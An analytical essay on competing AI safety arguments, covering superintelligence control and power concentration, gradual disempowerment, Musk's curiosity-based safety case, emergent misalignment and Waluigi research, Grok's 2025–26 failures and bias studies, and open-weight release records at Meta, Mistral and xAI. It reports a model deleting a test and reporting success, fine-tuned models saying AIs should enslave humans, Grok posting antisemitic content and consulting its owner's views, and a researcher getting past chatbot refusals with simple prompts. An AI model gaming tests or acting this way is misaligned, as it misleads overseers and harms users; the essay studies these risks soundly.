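Casey Newton objected in Platformer that the essay substitutes distribution for control. He compared superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, where a family that had tamed them knew they were dangerous and nobody proposed giving one to every person for safety. Because frontier agents were hard to constrain even in tests, he saw no reason to speed up both their improvement and their distribution.

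Zuckerberg's best reply is that control by itself does not make people safe. If a laboratory or a government had an obedient superintelligence and nobody else had anything comparable, everyone would depend on its owner's restraint. Newton himself called the concentration of AI power "terrifying". The guarded labs have not settled how to prevent it. Keeping weights private and giving new models first to selected users both leave the laboratory with the strongest system. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal uses of its Astra model when it thought the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Platformer described the pause as a first for the industry, but OpenAI made the decision under its own rules. Amodei's plan for outside checks would help restrain companies but also give the government more power.

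Newton is right that control has to come first. As Alexander argued in 2015, a superintelligence that nobody can control would be as useless to a dictator as to a billion private owners. But if developers do learn to control it, whoever is far ahead at that point may be impossible to challenge. Governments and companies therefore have to deal with the concentration of power before they know whether control will work. They can do some of this without publishing the most dangerous models, for example by limiting what one owner may do with its computers.

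### Losing influence without a takeover

Even a lasting balance among faithful AIs might leave people with little power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, loyalty and attention. As AI replaces those contributions, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. This can happen without any AI seizing power or disobeying anyone.

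Competition among many AIs, which is supposed to protect people, can push them to give up control. A shop owner, for example, might review every decision her agent makes about prices, suppliers and advertising, while a rival lets his agent act at once and wins her customers. Her agent, faithfully serving her wish to stay in business, then advises her to stop reviewing. Each owner who follows such advice makes a sensible choice, but eventually the agents run every shop on the street, and any owner who takes back control goes bankrupt.

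A similar change could affect governments. A state that collects most of its revenue from data centres depends less on its citizens' work, much as some oil-rich states do now. Citizens might keep their formal rights, but they would have less power to defend them by striking or refusing to cooperate.

Zuckerberg partly answers this in his essay. He expects people's abilities to grow along with automation, and he argues that computing power will always be limited, so using it to replace a worker means not using it to invent something more valuable. This is a reason to expect some work to remain for people, but it does not guarantee that the work will pay well or give workers much bargaining power. He also wants people to direct most of the world's computing power, but the shop owner still directs her agent in that sense after she stops checking what it does.

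Kulveit and colleagues are making a forecast, and they may underestimate institutions. Pensioners do little paid work yet have considerable political influence, because they vote and own property. Their position depends on other people respecting those rights, including workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. AIs and the companies that run them would have no such expectation, so people would need laws that keep important decisions with humans even when giving them to AIs is cheaper.

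## Whether a truth-seeking AI would be a safe one

If the strongest AI had its own reasons for wanting people to survive, people would depend less on laws and rival AIs for protection. Musk expects an AI that tries to understand the universe to want this, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He could be wrong about how such an AI would treat people, or about whether anyone can build one. xAI already presents Grok as truth-seeking, so Grok offers some evidence on what xAI can build.

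### Interest without care

Scott Alexander replied to Musk in Astral Codex Ten five days after xAI's launch. He liked Musk's aim and shared his unease about companies programming one culture's morality into AI. But he pointed out that people can be interested in something without caring about it. A biologist fascinated by fruit flies breeds them, mutates them and throws them away. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and might make half of humanity miserable to compare the two halves.

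A truth-seeking AI could also lose interest in people. Alexander wrote that scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and, once they found out, gone back to other experiments, such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. An AI that had watched people flourish for a thousand years might likewise want to learn about something else.

He also doubted that an AI would need living people in order to study them. It might scan everyone, run simulations from the scans and use their atoms for something else. The simulations could be crude. The citizens in the computer game SimCity are little more than a set of preferences about traffic, and if models that simple were enough to answer the AI's questions, it would have no reason to run better ones.

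Yudkowsky and Soares reached a similar conclusion in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They argued that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. People spend most of their time sleeping, eating, working and looking after one another, and an AI could discover more by covering the planet with laboratories.

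As a counterexample, Musk reminded Patel that people have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees. But American laboratories also experimented on chimpanzees for decades, and stopped partly because they had found other methods. Curiosity explains those experiments better than it explains why the retired animals went to sanctuaries, which happened because people felt they owed them something.

### The premise that would rescue the argument

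Musk's best defence, from 2026, is that an AI would gain very little by removing humanity and would lose a great deal of information. To test this, let *F* be what the AI learns in a year by leaving people free, *S* what it could learn about them in some cheaper way, such as by simulation, and *R* what else it could discover with the resources that free people use. It learns more by leaving people free only if

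*F* − *S* > *R*

Musk is probably right that *R* would be small for an AI with the whole solar system to work with. But *F* − *S* might be even smaller. Suppose the AI would learn 100 units a year from free people, 99.5 from simulations, and 1 from using people's resources elsewhere. It would then learn more by replacing people, even though they take up almost none of its resources and it finds them very interesting.

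Extinction is permanent, which strengthens the defence. An AI cannot know what it will want to find out in a million years, so a careful one would hesitate to destroy the only humans it could study. But it could preserve humans for future study, as museums and seed banks preserve specimens, by keeping a few thousand people captive or storing frozen embryos.

Musk's argument therefore needs a further premise, that only a large and free humanity can teach the AI what it wants to know, however much it has already learned. That might be true of an AI that wanted to see how human history would go without interference, as a naturalist watches wild animals. But an AI could want to understand the universe without wanting this. An AI that did want to watch history unfold might also decline to cure diseases or stop wars, since doing so would interfere with what it was observing.

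*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right kind of curiosity is as hard to specify as the right morality. Most people would rather hear gossip than learn how many valence electrons carbon has, although the fact about carbon is far more important. What people find interesting depends on what they value, so an AI would need human values to find the same things interesting. Even then, the AI might not be kind, because people seem to prefer stories about conflict to stories about harmony.

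The argument would also succeed if the AI cared about people for their own sake. In an interview with the *Economist*, transcribed by Cockatoo, Musk said he hoped AI would care about humanity and want people to be happy, though he still called truth-seeking and curiosity the most important things for safety. But an AI that cared about people would protect them even after they stopped being interesting, so its curiosity would add little to their safety.

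### Rewarding an AI for curiosity

Suppose xAI had settled on the right kind of curiosity. It would still have to train an AI to have it. Developers do much of this by *reinforcement learning*, in which they reward some actions and penalise others. Alexander imagined Musk rewarding an AI whenever it acted curious. The AI goes to Guatemala and uncovers lost Mayan cities, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity that anyone sets. But several different aims could produce this behaviour:

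- The AI might want to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, since there would be nothing left to be unsure about.
- It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would complicate matters.
- It might seek out complexity as information theory defines it, and replace people with random noise, which is more complex by that definition.

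Noise would score higher because random text carries more information than meaningful text. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that each letter of ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information, because readers can guess most letters from what came before. A character chosen at random from 26 letters and a space carries log₂ 27 bits, or about 4.75. By this measure, a page of random characters contains more than four times as much information as a page of ordinary English.

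Rewarding an AI for truthful answers leaves a similar gap, because a developer can reward only the answers that a grader accepts as true, and the AI may learn to satisfy the grader. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that an AI trained to seek the truth would not reliably come to value it. Patel gave Musk an everyday example of a model that is told to write a program that passes a test, but instead deletes the test and reports success. Testing an AI's designs against physics, as Musk proposed, makes that kind of cheating harder but does not show whether the AI is honest about its own plans.

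### An AI that still takes orders

Alexander accepted that every developer has this problem and did not think anyone had solved it. He preferred an AI that follows orders because its makers could correct their mistakes. Musk could order an obedient AI to be as curious as possible, and if it began vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI built with curiosity as its basic aim would have no reason to obey him.

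Alexander also saw practical advantages in an obedient AI. Companies can sell it for office work, so they find many of its faults while it is still weak. They might later ask a slightly superhuman version to help with alignment research, whereas a curious AI might be more interested in insects.

Alexander's argument assumes that an AI will stay obedient as it becomes more intelligent, and Musk expects that it will not. Training an AI to obey might produce one that only looks obedient, just as rewarding curiosity might produce one that wants random noise. An obedient superintelligence would also give its owner enormous power. Alexander respected Musk's reluctance to become a dictator, but noted that Musk could not take back a goal once he had built it in. xAI has largely followed Alexander's advice, since it trains Grok to obey a ranking of instructions.

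### Waluigi and narrow training

Musk also feared that an AI trained to be good could easily flip into its opposite, an idea known as the Waluigi effect. Alexander saw little evidence for this in 2023. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism, and he had never seen it switch to admiration. Even after he had prompted it to praise several historical figures, it refused to praise Hitler. He added that if teaching a trait did create its opposite, training an AI to be curious would also create an incurious version that preferred moon rocks to people.

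Later research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code, is a better test of the idea. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, for example saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

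Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it for a reason such as a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples affects what models learn.

Another of their experiments suggests that the Waluigi effect is not the cause, although this result resembles it. The researchers repeated the training on a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to behave well. It went wrong too, and more often than the version that had been trained to behave well. If moral training were the cause, the base model should have been safer. The base model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to hide their questions inside a web application, and they were less sure that it went wrong more often than that it went wrong at all.

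Explanations of emergent misalignment differ. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified internal activity it called a "toxic persona", which weakened when the researchers retrained the model on good data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the theory behind this, in which a model learns many characters from the text it reads, including villains, and later training selects one as the assistant. On this theory, training on insecure code shifts the model towards a villain, because a villain is more likely than a competent assistant to write such code.

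*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training wears away earlier safety training, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the result for base models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found neither a shared direction of misalignment nor a change of persona. Across 12 combinations of model and data, answers were worse when questions were closer to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. None of these explanations attributes the danger to teaching a model morality, and one treats that teaching as a protection that narrow training wears away.

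#### A theorem about Luigi

The best support for Musk's worry is mathematical. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a model as a blend of personas. Each persona *i* gives every possible output a probability *P*ᵢ and has a weight *β*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The model's own probabilities are

*P*(output) ∝ *P*₁(output)^*β*₁ × *P*₂(output)^*β*₂ × …

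Suppose developers raise Luigi's weight by *δ* but keep the model's overall behaviour almost the same. Something has to cancel Luigi's extra pull. In the simplest case, only Waluigi opposes Luigi, pulling in exactly the opposite direction with *s* times the strength, and no friendly persona loses weight. Then, for small changes,

rise in Waluigi's weight ≥ (*δ* − *e*)/*s*

where *e* is how much the developers let behaviour change, on a scale where Luigi's extra pull counts as *δ*. If *δ* is 0.10, *e* is 0.02 and *s* is 0.5, Waluigi's weight rises by at least 0.16.

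The result depends on the limit *e*. If developers let behaviour change by as much as Luigi's extra pull would change it, *e* equals *δ* and Waluigi does not have to grow at all. Developers restrict how far fine-tuning moves a model to avoid damaging its abilities, but they fine-tune it to change its behaviour. The proof is not specific to morality, so strengthening a truth-loving persona under the same limit would also strengthen whatever opposes it, as Alexander had predicted.

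Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found Waluigi inside a real model. Within the same framework, they proved that bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening Luigi alone. This result suggests a way to improve moral training, whereas Musk wanted to avoid such training.

Research on narrow training better supports Musk's warning about teaching an AI to lie. Betley and colleagues report that other teams fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and saw misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Training a model to mislead people about one subject can therefore make it behave worse in general. But the advice was dangerous as well as wrong, and these experiments did not test whether training a chatbot to be tactful about politics does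 similar damage.

### Grok's failures in 2025

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about other things. One user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary received an account of violence against white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without permission at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

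The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. According to *No Grok No*, a commentary on LessWrong, that change was an instruction to Grok not to criticise particular people. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could see the instructions it gave Grok.

#### The antisemitic posts

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. It also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if there was good evidence for them. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started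 calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed the posts on old instructions that an update had accidentally restored on the night of 7 July, rather than on this instruction, which many people had assumed was the cause. The old instructions stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. After experimenting with them, the company blamed three, which told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like an engaging human. xAI said these three led Grok to repeat the views of extremist users.

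The programmer Simon Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He also found the instruction about political incorrectness in the prompt for Grok 4, a model xAI released the day after the posts. These findings make it harder to blame that instruction alone, but also show that outsiders could not rely on the published prompts to learn what Grok's instructions were.

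If xAI's explanation is right, Grok went wrong by trying to please its users. Musk said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". In that case Grok was not seeking the truth, so the episode is poor evidence that a truth-seeking AI would be dangerous. It is better evidence that a company can ask for well-substantiated claims and get something else. Yudkowsky and Soares drew that lesson, writing that the plan had misfired because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI.

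#### Looking up the owner's opinions

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer to whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for Grok's earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for each side. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reported similar searches on abortion and immigration.

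The prompt Willison obtained did not mention Musk's views. He guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its owner and Musk as the owner of xAI, and so looked up Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. xAI similarly said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Nobody at xAI seems to have intended this behavior. It is more worrying than a badly written instruction because an engineer could not have found it by reading the prompt.

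xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its "independent analysis" and not from the beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told Grok not to search the internet for information about itself, because a search for its surname had turned up the MechaHitler joke. Willison noted that xAI later extended this ban to cases where users ask for such a search. The ban was sensible, since the sources were unreliable, but xAI was now protecting a truth-seeking AI from error by telling it where not to look. According to The Decoder, xAI also intended to correct the model itself.

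### Accuracy and political slant

People on X often ask Grok whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 such requests made in English to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. They then compared the bots' answers with professional fact-checkers' ratings on 100 posts. According to the abstract, the Grok bot agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%.

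Those figures are better than they look, because the professionals agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. With just 100 posts, the difference between the two bots means little. When the researchers used Grok through xAI's developer service, it agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with one another, so the underlying model was more accurate than the bot that X's users saw.

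The philosopher Dan Williams used findings like these to argue that Musk had failed to pull Grok far from expert opinion, according to Hvylya. Grok labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats'. This reflects well on Grok as a fact-checker, and it also suggests that an owner has limited power to change what a model treats as true. That limit would be reassuring if the owner wanted the model to treat something false as true.

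Grok did worse in a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained a factual error, compared with nearly 52% of Grok's, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). If each chatbot answered the same number of election questions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 31%. When answers were biased, those three leaned left and Grok mostly leaned right. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini neutrally worded questions in February 2026 and found multiple errors, not all Grok's.

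Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for evaluating AI, published a test that favours Grok. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* placed four models on a seven-point political scale. All four came out left of centre, with Grok and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. Grok was also harsher on Musk's companies than the other models were. But it was the most likely to take extreme positions, which an average can hide. A model that answers 1 to half the questions and 7 to the rest has the same average as one that always answers 4.

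#### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by Grok, with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its articles on American politicians with Wikipedia's and finds that Grokipedia makes left and right look further apart. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion law in 2019, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A political text classifier estimated the chance that the author supported conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 100% for Grokipedia's.

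The added words are accurate, so this would be slanted but not false. The classifier was surely overconfident, though, since describing a politician's views doesn't mean sharing them.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek models to judge the neutrality of each encyclopaedia's articles on members of governments. Their ratings showed that Grokipedia was biased in favour of most politicians, more strongly for those on the economic right and less so for social liberals. Grok itself rated Grokipedia as biased. If its judgement is sound, a model can recognise a bias that it also produces, so better knowledge of the world will not by itself make its answers fair.

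#### The midterm elections

By 2026 xAI was strongly promoting Grok as neutral. A spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence, engineered to pursue maximum truth", according to Attack of the Fanboy. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told both models to name one candidate without hedging.

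Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones. Grok was no more partisan than GPT in this test. Both models' answers were hardly neutral, though they were not errors, because facts alone cannot settle whom someone should vote for.

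Much of Grok's preference seems to have come from what it read. It found a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and material from X for 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reported that without web access Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. An AI can weigh its sources honestly and still reach a slanted answer if its searches are slanted. Parikh thought that the choice of search terms revealed a model's implicit values.

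The companies' own apps refused the question, although Parikh got around this with simple prompts, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. By 2025, xAI had written a rule for such cases into Grok 4's instructions, which are reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025). The rule let Grok ignore demands for a partisan answer and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Begeek also reported that Convovo had noticed additional, invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests. Outsiders still could not be sure they knew all of Grok's instructions more than a year after xAI began publishing its prompts.

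### From Grok to a superintelligence

This record is evidence of how well xAI controls its model. By xAI's account, people made unapproved changes to what Grok told the public in February and May 2025. In July, old instructions returned by accident. Ordinary checks on software changes could prevent such failures. Grok's searches for Musk's opinions are harder to prevent, because they came from the model's reasoning about who had made it. Musk's safety argument requires xAI to give a superintelligence one particular motive and be sure it has not acquired another, but in 2025 xAI could not do that reliably with a chatbot.

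The record is much weaker evidence about how a curious superintelligence would treat people. Grok answers users' questions, but none of these studies measured whether it wants to find anything out. Even a perfect accuracy score would not answer Alexander's objection, since a scientist can describe fruit flies accurately and then kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that how a company trains a young AI to talk has little bearing on what it would pursue as a superintelligence. If they are right, neither the MechaHitler episode nor a polite, accurate Grok would show what a later Grok would want.

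xAI could at least correct its mistakes. In July 2025 it saw the posts, switched the bot off, worked out which instructions to blame and removed them, and Grok did nothing to prevent this. Alexander preferred obedient AI because it allows that kind of correction. Musk does not expect people to be able to control a superintelligence, so xAI would have to get its motives right beforehand, without the public failures that have taught it most of what it knows about Grok's faults.

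## Whether the companies' releases matched their claims

Anyone can check which models a company has published, although nobody can yet observe how a superintelligence would treat people. A company that believes publishing weights is safer should keep doing it even when it costs the company money. It costs the most when the model is the company's best and the company sells access to it, because hosting firms can then offer the same model for less and rivals can build on it. Releasing last year's model, or one the company never planned to sell, is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe.

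### Meta

| Date | Model | Weights | Main terms | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers only, until the leak | Research only | Open research |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Public | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users | Outside scrutiny and wider access |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Public | Same user limit | Openness is safer, and Meta does not sell models |
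| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Two models public, the largest still in training | Same user limit; no rights for companies based in the EU | Openness is good for developers and for Meta |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Withheld | Meta's own service | Safety |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public | Apache 2.0 | Spreading AI widely |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Withheld | Meta's own service | Safety, among other concerns |
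| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public | Branding, a revenue limit and banned uses | Access to the best models for everyone |

From 2023 to 2025, Meta generally released the weights of the best language models it had finished, which none of the more closed labs did. It lost few sales by doing so, because selling models was not its business. When it entered that business with Muse Spark, it did not release the model's weights.

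Press reports disagree about what happened next. A *New York Times* story, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026), dated Muse Spark's release to July 2026. Meta had actually launched it in April and began selling access in July. The story also described Glimmer as nearly identical to Muse Spark, which would "remain closed". But Glimmer has only 30 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), and Meta distilled it from the larger model. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta also planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. eWeek, in *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026), expected this within weeks.

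Meta did it after just over nine, publishing Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The model has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives no version number, but the developers of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, titled their post *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, also thought it was probably version 1.2 with further safety training. So Meta kept its promise.

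By then Meta also had less to lose from the release than it would have had in August. Version 1.3 was already out, and three days earlier Meta had launched Muse Wonder, its strongest family of models, as a closed service. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most capable models, partly for safety reasons, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

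Meta's approach is close to OpenAI's, since both companies keep their strongest models closed and have published weaker ones. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement two months earlier that the most dangerous scenario is a laboratory keeping powerful models for itself. Meta could reply that it sells access to Muse Wonder and so is not keeping it for itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic could say the same about most of their models. Meta still gives away more below the top of its range than either company does.

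On a July 2025 earnings call quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, Zuckerberg had already said that Meta had never published everything. He gave safety near superintelligence as one reason for holding models back. The other was that some models were getting too big for most people to use, so sharing them might be "primarily helping competitors". A year earlier he had written that publishing any given model did not give away a massive advantage. That argument fits a company that makes its money from something other than models, but by July 2025 Meta was about to compete on them.

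#### The safety case for Muse Spark Open

Meta said it had withheld Muse Spark earlier in the year because of safety concerns, according to eWeek, so it needed to explain what had changed by the October release. Meta gave the open version additional safety training and said that the model met the thresholds in its framework. But retraining can undo this kind of safeguard, and the framework requires tests on a retrained version. The announcement does not include results from those tests, though Meta promised a full evaluation report. It also does not mention the review by independent directors that Zuckerberg promised in August.

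Lambert placed Muse Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so releasing it probably added little risk. Meta has therefore not yet had to decide whether to publish a model with abilities that no other open model has.

#### The licence

The revenue limit in the Muse licence affects more companies than Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users, which applied to only a few giants. Lambert reports that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta before they deploy Muse Spark Open. Many regional supermarket chains exceed that threshold, which is $240 million a year. Companies may use the model internally for research and applications, but products built on it must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept Meta's list of forbidden uses.

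The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. Zuckerberg's August essay defended distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta therefore wants to be free to learn from its rivals' models while placing conditions on what others learn from its own. Lambert expected many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. That would make the model more open in practice, but a cautious hospital or bank cannot rely on Meta to overlook violations.

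### Mistral

| Date | Model | Weights | Main terms | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Public | Apache 2.0 | An alternative to an AI oligopoly |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Withheld | Paid service, including through Microsoft | Revenue from businesses |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Public | Research only; businesses pay | Revenue from businesses |
| Spring 2025 | Mistral Small 3.1 and Medium 3 | Small public, Medium withheld | Apache 2.0 for Small | A free model beside a paid one |
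| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Public | Apache 2.0 | Open models at the top of the range |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Public from 29 October | Firms that sell access to models need a separate deal | Customers own and control their AI |

Mistral told its investors in 2023 that it would reserve its strongest models for paying customers, so keeping Mistral Large closed followed its plan, though it surprised people who knew the company from its free downloads. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, recalls that Mistral's 2024 partnership with Microsoft brought accusations that it had abandoned open source. Mensch told her that the company was fully committed to open source, though it earned money from closed models, and that openness helped it hire researchers when it could not match its rivals' pay. OpenAI's founders had privately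 given recruitment as a reason for openness in 2016.

Mistral has since become more open than it originally planned to be. It was already selling access to its flagship model, Large 4, when it published the model's roughly one trillion weights. No other 2026 release by the three companies is such good evidence of conviction. Mistral called the model open-weight when it launched a preview on 6 October, although its documentation still listed the weights and licence as "coming soon", as Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out. It published the weights 23 days later, after further training raised the model's score on a test of programming in a terminal from 28% to 41%. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the new score put the model just ahead of GLM-5.3.

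#### Who may host Large 4

Mistral Large 4's licence is more restrictive than Large 3's. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that people may use, change and pass on the model, even commercially, unless they or an affiliated company sell hosted access to models. Such a company, whatever its size, needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use. Moonshot has a similar rule for Kimi K3, but it applies only to groups with at least $20 million in revenue.

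Mistral's control over who may host Large 4 matters because few organisations can run the model themselves. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and a compressed one needs four. A large hospital with its own data centre could download the model and run it without paying Mistral, but a small clinic would have to rent it from a hosting firm that Mistral has approved. The licence would let Mistral refuse to approve any other firm, which Apache 2.0 would not have allowed. The clinic would then depend on a single supplier, which is the situation Mensch has warned Europe about. Mistral has not done this, and Microsoft and other companies also offer the model.

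#### Refusals as a selling point

Mistral's attitude to safeguards has changed more than its attitude to openness. In 2023 it published a model that gave instructions for killing people, and left moderation to whoever built on it. In 2026 it advertised that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests on average, the highest rate it had measured among open models. It reported 94% for Kimi K3 and 87% for GLM-5.3. Mistral would have little reason to train for this or advertise it if it still thought a model's maker had no responsibility for how the model is used.

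KIberblick also reports that Mistral admitted it had seen since the preview that the model might make attacks on other people's systems easier, and said it would tighten the safeguards over the coming months. It published the weights anyway, so the tighter safeguards will not reach copies that people have already downloaded. The preview resembled the staged release that the founders had promised investors, but Mistral ended it before it had finished addressing the risk it found.

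### xAI

| Date | Model | Weights | Main terms | What Musk said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Grok-1 | Public | Apache 2.0 | Announced it days after suing OpenAI |
| August 2025 | Grok 2.5 | Public | No training of other AI systems | It was xAI's best model of the previous year |
| Promised for about February 2026 | Grok 3 | Not public by mid-July 2026 | None published | Repeated the promise in February |
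| July 2025 onwards | Grok 4 and its successors | Withheld | xAI's own service | Older models would become open later |

Musk's safety argument does not depend on openness, so xAI could keep every model closed without contradicting it. But he attacked OpenAI in court for keeping its technology closed. In August 2025 he wrote that Grok 2.5 was now open source and promised that Grok 3 would be too "in about 6 months", according to The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025). Grok 4 was already on sale, so Grok 2.5 was two generations old.

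Grok 2.5's licence was also much narrower than Grok-1's. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* described it as non-commercial, and Analytics Insight's *Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reported that it barred people from using the model to train other AI systems or build competing ones. Because of those limits, Grok 2.5 is not open source in the strict sense.

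When someone asked in February 2026 whether Grok 3 would still become open, Musk answered "Yes". This only repeated the earlier pledge, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) wrote that it fulfilled it. The pledge's six-month deadline passed that month, and by mid-July there was still "nothing to show for it", as It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* put it. Grok 3 was by then well over a year old, and xAI would probably have lost little by publishing it, so the delay suggests that openness was not a priority for the company.

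xAI has been readier to publish ordinary software. It released the code that ranks posts on X in January 2026 and updated it in May, as promised. In July it published the code of Grok Build, its programming assistant, for a less comfortable reason. Users had discovered that running the tool in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's storage, and one person reported losing control of passwords, photographs and documents this way. Musk promised to delete the data, and by the day after the backlash xAI had switched the feature off and released the code, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. Outsiders can read the code to see whether the program still uploads their files, which is the kind of scrutiny that billions of weights do not allow. They cannot use it to check that xAI has deleted what it already had. As with Grok's system prompts in 2025, xAI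 became more open after an embarrassment.

### How open the open models are

In their 2024 study *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse questioned how open such releases are. They assessed more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation, licences and means of access. They argued that openness has many parts and comes in degrees, so a single feature such as downloadable weights cannot settle whether a model is open. Many systems described by their makers as open source were "open weight" at best, with little disclosed about the training data, a practice they called open-washing. They pointed out that the open-source label has legal value in Europe because the AI Act treats open-source models more leniently.

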